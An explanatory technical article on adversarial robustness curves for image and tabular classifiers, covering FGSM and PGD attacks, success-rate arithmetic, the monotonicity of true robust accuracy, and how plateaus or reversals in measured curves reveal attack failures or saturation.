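# Non-monotonic robustness curves: why measured accuracy loss can level off or shrink at large perturbation budgets

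## Budgets, attacks and accuracy curves

A robustness curve plots a machine-learning classifier's accuracy against the size of the changes that an attacker may make to its inputs. Researchers draw such curves mostly for image classifiers. Accuracy usually falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes, but some published curves drop and then flatten, and others drop and then climb, as though large changes harmed the model less than moderate ones. A curve that falls and then climbs is non-monotonic, and the plot alone rarely shows whether the unusual shape comes from the model or from the attack used to measure its accuracy.

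An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

An attack is a meaningful test only if the alteration is limited, because an attacker with no limit could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore count an altered input as adversarial only if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original is at most some small number ε, the perturbation budget. The perturbation set of an original input contains all the altered inputs that the budget permits. An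 untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The attacks below are untargeted unless a passage mentions a target, and the attacker can inspect the whole model.

### Measuring the size of a change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in a grey picture and three per pixel in a colour one. Image files usually store each number as a whole level from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Take a picture of three grey pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), which an attacker changes to (0.23, 0.50, 0.86). The differences are +0.03, 0 and −0.04. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three common ways (norms) to turn such a list of differences into one size:

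- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, here 0.04.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that changed, here 2. In colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs.

The choice of norm determines what the attacker can do. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 allows the change above, and also allows a shift of 0.04 in every pixel. The change above exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.04 and an ℓ0 budget of 1, although the ℓ0 budget allows the attacker to turn one pixel from black to white.

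The most common budget in this literature is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. It lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel at level 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Some papers write the same budget simply as 8. Differences in units cause confusion. Goodfellow and colleagues give the size of a one-level change for GoogLeNet as 0.007, rather than the 0.004 it would be on a scale from 0 to 1, because GoogLeNet converts pixels to a different scale. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable either. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

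### FGSM and PGD

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts the most probable class. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. If an attacker changes the logits to (1, 1.5, 0), the probability of the correct class drops to 0.33, the loss rises to 1.10, and the model's prediction is wrong.

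Most attacks try to raise this loss as a good but imperfect proxy for causing an error. In a ten-class problem, a model may assign a probability of 11% to the correct class and a little under 10% to each of the others. Its prediction is then correct even though the loss is 2.2. If it instead assigns 45% to the correct class and 55% to a single other class, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.8.

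Checking every permitted image is hopeless. At 8/255 each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole-level values, and the attacker may combine them freely. So attacks follow the gradient, which states for each pixel how fast the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

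x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient. The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to +1 or −1, discarding its size. Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel picture is (0.7, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.04. FGSM returns (0.24, 0.46, 0.94), moving each pixel by the whole budget, including the last one, which hardly affects the loss. If the loss rose in a straight line, no permitted change could raise it further. Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM does find the worst case for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. A neural network's loss curves, so FGSM may miss the worst case. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method's inventors designed it for speed, not to find the best attack.

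Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each of them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, with this update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the perturbation set if a step moves it outside. In the ℓ∞ norm, the projection simply moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to a distance of exactly ε.

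Step size and number of steps together limit how far the search can move. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of ε = 8 brightness levels, a step size of α = 2 and 7 steps, so a pixel could move 14 levels in total, enough to reach the edge of the allowed set and come partway back. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues used a step size of 0.15ε in most of their experiments, with 20 steps for attacks that could inspect the model, which allows a total movement of 3ε at any budget. Smaller steps follow a curved loss surface more closely, but more of them are needed to cover the same distance.

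A random start means that the search begins at a random point of the perturbation set instead of at the original image. The attacker can repeat the whole run from several such points and needs only one of them to work. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their networks at ε = 0.3 with 40 steps. One start left accuracy at 93.2%, and 20 starts brought it down to 90.4%. With 100 steps and 20 starts it was 89.3%. (Without the random start, the procedure goes by the name of basic iterative method, or BIM.)

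Pixel values must also stay within their valid range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual method, value-clipping, in which the attack raises any value below 0 to 0 and lowers any value above the maximum to the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.90 with a budget of 0.20 could otherwise rise to 1.10, but clipping stops it at 1.00. Very bright and very dark pixels can therefore change by the full budget in only one direction.

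All these settings change the result, sometimes by a lot. Mądry and colleagues report 87.3% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images. At ε = 8 the same network scores 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Only the attack differs between the last three figures. We therefore distinguish the true curve from a measured curve. The true curve shows accuracy against a perfect attacker, who finds an error whenever the perturbation set contains one. A measured curve shows accuracy against a particular attack, so an image is counted as correctly classified if the attack misses the error.

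### Accuracy, accuracy drop and success rate

Suppose a model correctly classifies 8,700 of the 10,000 images in a test set. Its clean accuracy is 87%. An attacker then perturbs the images within a fixed budget, and the model still classifies 5,300 correctly. Its robust accuracy is 53% of all 10,000 images. The accuracy drop is the difference, 34 percentage points.

The attack success rate usually has a smaller denominator. In the definition that Dong and colleagues use for untargeted attacks, only images that the model classified correctly beforehand count, since there is no achievement in fooling a model that was already wrong. The attack overturned 3,400 of 8,700 correct answers, so the success rate is 39%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% would give 47%, which is the error rate under attack and includes 1,300 mistakes that the attacker did nothing to cause. The conversion is

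robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

or, with these numbers, 87% × (1 − 0.39) = 53%.

This works only if the images that the model already misclassified still count as errors. Careful evaluators record them as errors at distance zero. If the attack runs on all 10,000 images and accuracy is computed from the resulting predictions, some wrong answers may accidentally become right. If 100 do, measured accuracy rises to 54% while the success rate remains 39%. The conversion fails for targeted attacks, because an image that ends up in a wrong class other than the target counts as both a failed attack and a model error. Dong and colleagues also compute targeted success over the whole test set. Carlini and colleagues warn that papers differ on whether success requires the original image to have been classified correctly, so it is worth checking the denominator before comparing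 two success rates.

### Drawing the curve

An evaluator can use an attack to produce an accuracy curve in two ways. One is to choose a list of budgets, run the attack separately at each, and plot the accuracies. The other is to find the size of the smallest change that fools the model on each image, then count how many of these sizes fall within each budget.

Suppose the smallest successful distances for ten images, in units of 1/255, are 0, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 20, 27 and 40. The model already misclassifies the image at distance 0, so clean accuracy is 90%. Four distances are 8 or less, so accuracy at 8/255 is 60%. Seven are 16 or less, so accuracy at 16/255 is 30%. Nine are 32 or less, so accuracy at 32/255 is 10%.

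An accuracy curve computed from sorted distances can never rise, however bad the attack, because an image misclassified at one budget is counted as misclassified at every larger one. When the attack is run separately at each budget, accuracy can rise, since the attack may fool the model on some image at 8/255 and fail on the same image at 16/255. Attacks that work within a fixed budget, such as FGSM and PGD, can also be used to find distances. Dong and colleagues searched over ε for the smallest budget at which each image is misclassified, and Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar shortcut to save computation. This is sensible if the aim is to estimate the true curve, but the plot would show no rise in accuracy even if the underlying attack became weaker at large budgets.

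*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) provides an example of an ordinary curve, for a CIFAR-10 model credited to Engstrom and colleagues. The model had gone through adversarial training (training on attacked images) at 8/255 and was tested using PGD with 200 steps. It is respectable but not exceptional, since RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists another CIFAR-10 model with 59.53% accuracy at 8/255 under a standard battery of attacks. The table shows the Engstrom model's curve beside two invented ones.

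| Curve | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model listed by Shaeiri and colleagues, robust accuracy | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| The same model, attack success rate (calculated) | 0% | 39% | 79% | 99% |
| Sketched plateau, robust accuracy (invented) | 87% | 53% | 40% | 40% |
| Sketched reversal, robust accuracy (invented) | 87% | 53% | 40% | 61% |

The real model loses 34 points of accuracy over the first eight levels of budget, 35 over the next eight and 17 over the following sixteen. The loss slows at the end because little accuracy remains. The final accuracy of 1% is below the 10% that random guessing would score on ten classes because the attacker picks each change to exploit the model's weaknesses.

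A robustness curve can fall slowly without levelling off. Shaeiri and colleagues also took an adversarially trained model and trained it further at 32/255. Its accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, from 33% on clean images to 28%, 24% and 16%. Those accuracies are low, but at 32/255 the model was still much more accurate than the one with 87% clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues found curves that cross in the same way and concluded that comparing two models at a single budget can mislead.

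In the sketched plateau, doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 gains the attacker nothing. In the sketched reversal it costs the attacker a good deal: the success rate falls from 54% to 30%. The true curve cannot do this, because a larger budget still permits every smaller change, but measured curves can. The candidate explanations for the two shapes are these:

- Saturation. The true curve is itself flat over that stretch, and no better attack would lower it. This could account for a plateau but not for a reversal.
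- A one-step attack. FGSM tries a single altered image at each budget, and a different one each time.
- Training effects. Some training methods leave a model that copes better with a simple attack's large perturbations than with its small ones.
- Gradient masking, in which the model's gradients do not lead the attack to errors that exist nearby.
- Failed search. An iterative attack has too few steps, an unsuitable step size or a poor loss for the larger perturbation set.
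- A changed question. The horizontal axis shows something other than an upper limit, for instance the exact size of a random change, so that a larger value no longer includes the smaller ones.

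## Why the true curve can never rise

Because the true curve assumes a perfect attacker, it depends only on the model, the data and the way of measuring distance. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, gave it a formal definition. They write B(x, ε) for the perturbation set of an image x. If f(x′) is the class that the model predicts for an altered image x′, their curve is

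r(ε) = P( some x′ in B(x, ε) has f(x′) ≠ y )

where P is the probability over images x and their correct classes y. This is an error curve, so it goes up where an accuracy curve goes down. True robust accuracy is A(ε) = 1 − r(ε). On a test set, A(ε) is simply the share of images whose perturbation set contains no error, and A(0) is clean accuracy. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, use the same definition with any distance function in place of a norm.

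### Two proofs

Let ε₁ be smaller than ε₂. Any altered image within ε₁ of the original is also within ε₂ of it, so B(x, ε₁) lies inside B(x, ε₂). If the larger set contains no error, neither does the smaller one. Every image that is robust at ε₂ is therefore also robust at ε₁, so A(ε₂) ≤ A(ε₁).

This argument doesn't depend on how neural networks work. The model's errors could lie anywhere, including in a thin shell around the original image with correct answers on both sides. A particular attack with a large budget may overshoot that shell, but a perfect attacker can still choose a small change that lands in it. Clipping pixels to their valid range doesn't affect the argument, because it rules out the same invalid images at every budget.

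The second proof uses distances. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image that the model misclassifies, with D(x) = 0 if the model already gets the original wrong. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the true curve as the share of test images with D(x) > ε. These distances are fixed before anyone chooses a budget. As ε grows it passes more of them, and an image whose distance it has passed never comes back. (If errors start just beyond some distance but not at it, there is no nearest error, and the two definitions can disagree at that single budget. Digital images have finitely many possible pixel values, so the problem does not arise for them.)

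Risse and colleagues describe the true curve as the distribution of the shortest distances between data points and the model's decision boundaries, the borders where its prediction changes. If the curve is steep between 8/255 and 16/255, many test images have their nearest error at a distance in that range, and if it is flat there, none do.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs assume that the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one did. On CIFAR-10, moving from an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows some new perturbations but rules out others. A plot that orders different kinds of budget by supposed severity can therefore show accuracy rising even when the evaluation has no errors.

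The attacker must also be free to use less than the full budget. Suppose a one-pixel image has the value 0.40, and the model misclassifies it only if the value is between 0.42 and 0.44. An attacker who can change the pixel by up to 0.05 succeeds by setting it to 0.43. An attacker who must change it by exactly 0.05 can reach only 0.35 or 0.45 and fails, although a change of exactly 0.03 would have worked. If the horizontal axis shows exact perturbation sizes, accuracy can therefore fall and then recover even against a perfect attacker.

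Evaluators usually keep the original class as the correct answer for every image in the perturbation set, which is reasonable only while the budget is too small to change what the image shows. In samples of 10,000 images from each of several datasets, Risse and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. With a budget of 0.07, or about 18/255, an attacker could turn one of those signs into a different one, and a model that correctly classified the new sign would be marked wrong. The true curve still could not rise, but its fall would include some of these correct answers as well as the model's mistakes. The proofs also hold if each altered image is relabelled by what it now shows, provided that the same image has the same label at every budget. The curve can rise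 if the evaluator marks answers against the original class at small budgets and against the new appearance at large ones.

The test images have to be the same at every budget. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images at 8/255 but, to save time, only the first 100 at 32/255. Those 100 may be easier to classify. Scionis and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed subset of 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm.

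Finally, the theorem assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same image. Some defences violate this assumption, such as one Dong and colleagues tested that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. The same altered image may then fool the model on one attempt and not on the next, so there is no fixed answer to whether a perturbation set contains an error. A weaker version of the theorem still holds if each altered image has a probability of being classified correctly and the attacker chooses the image with the lowest probability. Enlarging the set can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged, though results from individual runs will scatter around it. To check such defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend holding the randomness at one fixed value and verifying that attacks succeed. This also makes the model deterministic, so the original proofs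 apply again.

### The gap between measured and true accuracy

An attack can miss errors but cannot invent them, because any misclassified image that it returns within the budget is a genuine error. Measured accuracy M(ε) is therefore never lower than true accuracy:

M(ε) = A(ε) + g(ε), with g(ε) ≥ 0

The gap g(ε) is the share of test images on which the attack missed an existing error.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a closely related quantity, a model's "obscurity" to an attack, as the worst possible loss within the budget minus the loss that the attack achieves. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, obscurity equals g(ε). Researchers usually can't compute it exactly without the true curve, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, had 75%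 accuracy at 8/255 under its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10%, so the original attack must have missed errors on more than 65% of the images. For a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy at 2/255 fell from 75% to 0%.

Pooling many attacks gives a similar estimate. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compares each attack with the combined best results of all the tested attacks. This comparison shows how much of the gap the other attacks can close, but it can't detect an error that every attack misses.

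A reversal provides a lower bound without any second attack. Suppose measured accuracy rises from a at ε₁ to b at ε₂. The true curve cannot rise, and measured accuracy is never too low, so

A(ε₂) ≤ A(ε₁) ≤ M(ε₁) = a

and therefore

g(ε₂) = b − A(ε₂) ≥ b − a

In the reversal sketched above, accuracy rises from 40% at 16/255 to 61% at 32/255, so the attack must have missed errors on at least 21% of the test images at 32/255. The real figure is probably much higher, because 21% would be exact only if the attack found every error at 16/255 and true accuracy did not fall between the two budgets. If true accuracy at 32/255 were 1%, the attack would have missed errors on 60% of the images.

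The same trick works across norms. Göpfert and colleagues use the fact that the ℓ2 size of a change to d numbers is at most √d times its ℓ∞ size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so every change within an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most about 0.43, which is within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If measured accuracy is 70% under the first budget and 75% under the second, the ℓ2 attack must have missed errors on at least 5% of the images.

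A reversal can only show up in results at two or more budgets. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 of them reported results for only one budget. Those 12 papers could not have shown a reversal, however badly the attack failed.

### A worked example with five images

The table shows five invented images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack. The second column gives the distance from each image to its nearest error. "Found" means the attack found an error at that budget, "missed" means an error existed but the attack did not find it, and "none" means the perturbation set contained no error.

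| | Nearest error | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3/255 | found | found | found | missed |
| Image 2 | 6/255 | none | found | missed | missed |
| Image 3 | 7/255 | none | missed | found | missed |
| Image 4 | 12/255 | none | none | missed | found |
| Image 5 | 20/255 | none | none | none | missed |
| True accuracy | | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Measured accuracy | | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
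| Gap g(ε) | | 0% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy after reusing earlier examples | | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Running minimum of measured accuracy | | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An evaluator sees only whether the attack found an error. If it found none, the evaluator cannot tell from that result whether an error exists. The measured curve falls, goes flat and then rises by 20 points between 16/255 and 32/255. Because the true curve can never rise, the evaluator can conclude from the percentages alone that the attack missed an error on at least one of the five images at 32/255.

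The individual results give a better bound. The attack failed on images 1, 2 and 3 at 32/255, although it had fooled the model on each of them at some smaller budget, so at least three of the five results (60%) are certain misses. Most of these misses were not visible in the percentages because the attack newly succeeded on image 4, which partly offset the images it lost. Image 5 is a fourth miss, but the earlier results don't show it.

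The repair needs no extra computation. An altered image that the attack found at 8/255 is still permitted at every larger budget, so the evaluator can count the error at those budgets. This lowers the measured accuracies to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. They are still too high from 8/255 onwards because the attack missed some errors, but they are much closer to the true curve. Recording the actual size of each successful change also helps. If the attack on image 3 at 16/255 altered no pixel by more than eight levels, the error counts at 8/255 too.

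Readers of a published plot rarely have the individual results, but they can replace each accuracy with the lowest accuracy measured at that budget or any smaller one. This running minimum, shown in the last row, is also a valid upper limit on the true curve, though a looser one. However, it turns the reversal into a plateau, so someone who saw only the corrected curve might think the model's robustness had levelled off at 60%. An evaluator should therefore publish the uncorrected curve as well.

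### Why a plateau proves nothing by itself

If measured accuracy is 40% at both 16/255 and 32/255, the lower bound b − a is zero. True accuracy may be 40% at both budgets, or it may have dropped from 40% to 5% while the gap between measured and true accuracy grew from zero to 35 percentage points. The plotted points are the same in both cases. In the five-image example, measured accuracy stays at 60% between 8/255 and 16/255 while true accuracy halves.

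A plateau can be mathematically possible but still implausible. The creators of AI-Guardian, a defence presented at a major security conference, claimed that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of an image. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) remarks that this is mathematically possible, but only if the model has learned to ignore most of the image. He then attacked the official MNIST model at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and made it choose the target class 92% of the time. The monotonicity theorem allows a plateau at any height, so his suspicion came from knowing how image classifiers behave.

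If a stronger attack finds new errors at the larger budget, it disproves the plateau to that extent. Confirming the plateau requires a mathematical proof that no error exists within that budget for the images in question, because another attack could fail either because there are no new errors or because it missed them.

### Sampling error

Small reversals can arise by chance if the evaluator draws a new set of test images for each budget. The standard error measures how far accuracy on a random sample typically lies from accuracy on the whole population of images. For a sample of N images and an accuracy of p, it is

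√( p(1 − p) / N )

With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. For the difference between two independent samples of that size, it is about 2.2 points. If population accuracy is 40% at both budgets, measured accuracy will be more than 4.3 points higher on the second sample only about one time in forty. A rise of one or two points is therefore unremarkable, but the sketched rise of 21 points is nearly ten standard errors, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. The standard error of the difference falls to 0.7 points with 10,000 images per sample and grows to 6.9 points with 100.

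Sampling error cannot explain a rise in accuracy on a fixed set of images. The 1,000 images may not represent the population, but they are the same images at both budgets. If the number classified correctly rises from 400 to 401 at the larger budget, the attack missed at least one error there.

Even when the images are fixed, random starts can change the measured accuracy. The attack may begin at a lucky point at 8/255 and an unlucky one at 16/255. Suppose that, at each budget, a run has a 50% chance of finding an error on each of 50 of the 1,000 images, and that results on the other images never change. The number of errors found will then typically differ by about five between two runs, or half a percentage point. If measured accuracy rises at the larger budget for this reason, the attack has still missed real errors there, but that doesn't show that it works less well at large budgets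 in general. Repeating the run from several starts and keeping every error found should shrink the rise.

To judge a small reversal, a reader needs to know which of these kinds of chance affect the results, and by how much. Evaluations do not always report this. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) faults DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, for publishing results without any information about their variance.

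### From "likely flawed" to certainly

Carlini and colleagues turned the theorem into a practical check. If an attack's success rate ever decreases as the permitted distortion increases, they write, "the attack is likely flawed". In their checklist, they also tell evaluators to verify that a larger budget strictly increases the success rate. Taken literally, this is too strict, because an attack that already succeeds on every image cannot improve, and even a perfect attack's success rate can level off below 100%. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect attack's success rate will not decrease as the budget grows.

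"Likely" is the right word for someone looking at a published plot who does not know whether the test images changed between budgets, whether the model is random, or whether the horizontal axis shows an upper limit. It can become "certainly" once the evaluator has established the following:

- The same images, with the same labels, were in the test at both budgets.
- The model is deterministic, or its randomness was held at the same value throughout.
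- The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one did.
- Each successful altered image really is within its stated budget, measured after any clipping or rounding.

A single image that the attack defeats at the smaller budget but not at the larger one is then enough to prove that the attack missed an adversarial example at the larger budget. It doesn't show why the attack missed it. The code may have a bug, but a correctly programmed FGSM can also produce a reversal.

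## Saturation: plateaus that belong to the model

Saturation is a plateau in the true curve, so it would remain even if the attack were perfect. Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to establish it, but more often a plateau that looks like saturation could just as well come from a weak attack.

### The zero floor

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the accuracy drop cannot exceed clean accuracy. The Engstrom model in the first section has lost 86 of its 87 points at 32/255, so a larger budget can lower its accuracy by at most one more point. A plot of its accuracy drop would rise steeply and then level off near 87 points, even though the model has no robustness left.

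The ceiling also differs between models. The model that Shaeiri and colleagues trained further at 32/255 started from 33% accuracy, so it could lose at most 33 points. At 8/255 it loses 5 points while the Engstrom model loses 34, so it looks much better on a plot of accuracy drops, even though its accuracy at that budget is 28%, compared with 53% for the Engstrom model.

Undefended models reach the accuracy floor at small budgets. In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using PGD with 20 steps at 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 0.1%. An evaluator whose smallest budget was 8/255 would measure a flat curve for this network.

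A plateau at exactly zero needs no further evidence, since an attack cannot invent errors.

### The end of the pixel range

On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel is more than 0.5 away from the middle. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore turn any image into a solid grey picture. Suppose the model assigns this grey picture to class c. Every test image from another class then has an error in its perturbation set, so

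A(0.5) ≤ the share of test images that belong to class c

With ten equally common classes the limit is 10%, the same as random guessing. With unequal classes it can be much higher: if 90% of the test images belong to class c, the argument rules out only accuracies above 90%. (Whole pixel levels from 0 to 255 have no exact middle, so for 8-bit images the attacker needs 128/255, slightly more than 0.5.)

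At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other. If the model outputs at least two different classes, at least one of them is wrong for any given test image, so true accuracy is zero. Accuracy can plateau at 10% between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, but it must fall to zero at ε = 1.

The model must fail on some images at smaller budgets. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them is within d/2 of both. Whatever class the model assigns to this midpoint is wrong for at least one of the two originals, so the model cannot be robust on both at budgets above d/2.

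This reasoning also shows how long a true curve can stay flat. In the MNIST sample that Risse and colleagues examined, differently labelled digits were at least 0.88 apart. Suppose a classifier stored those 10,000 digits and gave any new image the label of the nearest one. Its accuracy on them would stay at 100% at every budget below 0.44, but at 0.5 the grey picture would reduce it to about 10%.

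Hua and colleagues measured several defences on MNIST at budgets from 8/255 to 152/255 (about 0.6). Against a one-step attack, accuracy first dropped below 50% at 96/255 for their own defence and at 72/255 for an older one. By the end of the range, every model had fallen to random guessing or worse, as the grey argument implies. The limit on MNIST is between 8.9% and 11.4%, depending on which digit the model predicts for the grey image, because the ten digits are not quite equally common in the test set.

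An evaluator can find the limit for a deterministic model by classifying a single grey picture. If measured accuracy is above that limit at a budget of 0.5 or more, the attack failed. Passing this test is much weaker evidence that the attack works. Hua and colleagues list it among their reasons to think that their defence does not obscure its gradients, but an attack could miss most errors at 50/255 and still do well at budgets so large that almost any change of that size ruins the image.

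A constant classifier never reaches zero accuracy. It gives the same answer to every image, so on ten equally common classes it scores 10% without an attack and at every budget up to 1. This exactly equals the grey limit, and the argument for zero accuracy does not apply because the model outputs only one class. The classifier is useless, but its flat 10% is real robustness, since no change to an image can change its answer and the attack success rate is 0% at every budget.

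Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to increase the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds every time, and they treat the failure of an unlimited attack as a sign that the attack was misused. This advice is sound for a model that responds to its input, but no budget is large enough to change the output of a constant classifier. An evaluator who sees a flat line at chance level should therefore count how many different classes the model outputs before blaming the attack.

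### Groups of images at different distances

A plateau can also form halfway down the curve. For example, suppose a test set consists of plain grey cards, half dark with a brightness of 0.48 and half light with a brightness of 0.90. A model classifies a card as light if its brightness is at least 0.50 and as dark otherwise, so it gets every unaltered card right. To cause an error, the attacker must brighten a dark card by only 0.02 but darken a light card by slightly more than 0.40.

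| Budget | Dark cards still correct | Light cards still correct | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | All | All | 100% |
| From 0.02 to 0.40 | None | All | 50% |
| Above 0.40 | None | None | 0% |

An evaluator who tests this model at 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 will measure 50% accuracy each time. A stronger attack would give the same results, because even FGSM finds every error at each budget if the model's score rises linearly with brightness. These tests stop too early, since 0.40 corresponds to 102/255. A test at 128/255 would give 0%.

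Real images rarely divide this neatly. Their distances to the nearest error usually spread out and overlap, so accuracy falls gradually instead of in steps. Large gaps are more likely when an evaluator combines very different images, such as an easy dataset and a hard one. Separate curves for each class or dataset would show which images keep average accuracy up, but they would not prove saturation, because an attack can also fail on one class and succeed on another. A measured curve for images of ballots also levels off at 50%, but vanishing gradients, discussed below, could also explain that plateau.

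### Features that the attacker cannot change

In tabular data, each input is a row of named quantities (features), such as the length of a web address or the number of connections a computer has made. An attacker may be able to change only some of these features, and the changed row must obey the rules of the domain as well as stay within the budget. If those rules are the same at every budget, the true curve still cannot rise.

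However, the perturbation set may stop growing as the budget rises. If the attacker can change only three features, each between 0 and 1, no change can have an ℓ2 size above √3, or about 1.73. Raising the budget from 2 to 5 therefore allows no new perturbations, and the true curve is flat from 1.73 onwards. It can level off at any height, because an attacker who controls every pixel can eventually replace the whole image, while one who controls only three features may never be able to make the model get the row wrong.

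*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested how well five neural-network designs detect botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, in traffic records from CTU, a Czech university. Each record has 756 features, of which the attacker can change 432, subject to 360 rules. For example, the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, and a packet cannot exceed 1,500 bytes. The attack first tries ten gradient steps, then runs 100 rounds of a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates its best candidates. Budgets are in the ℓ2 norm, and any altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

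| Model | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 86.5% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 56.1% | 40.8% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Four of these curves look saturated at the larger budgets. TabNet's certainly is, because it is at zero. RLN's plateau at 94% is an attack failure, although it looks just as convincing as STG's at 95.3%. Simonetto and colleagues kept the budget at the standard 0.5 and ran the genetic search for more rounds. Accuracy for both RLN and VIME fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Their true accuracy is therefore also zero at budgets of 1 and 5, where accuracy measured with the shorter search was 94% for RLN and 34% for VIME.

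STG (stochastic gates) and TabTransformer stayed robust at 0.5 even after 1,000 rounds. TabTransformer later fell to 86.5%, so it did not saturate over the whole range. That leaves STG as the only serious candidate for saturation above zero. Saturation is plausible for STG because it learns to select a subset of the features. If the attacker cannot change most of the selected features, extra budget would not help the attack. The study did not test this directly, but an evaluator could check whether STG's predictions depend on any of the 432 changeable features.

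The budget alone does not adequately explain STG's flat line. If the 432 features each ran from 0 to 1 and could vary freely, the perturbation set would keep growing until the budget reached √432, or about 20.8, far beyond the largest budget tested. The 360 rules may lower that limit considerably, but the curve does not show by how much.

There are also reasons to doubt the attack at ε = 5. On a set of loan applications, STG's measured accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the budget went from 1 to 5, so the attack must have missed errors on at least 10.4% of those applications at the larger budget. On the botnet data, the gradient steps alone, at a budget of 0.5, did not lower the accuracy of any of the five models, including TabNet, for which the genetic search found an error in every record.

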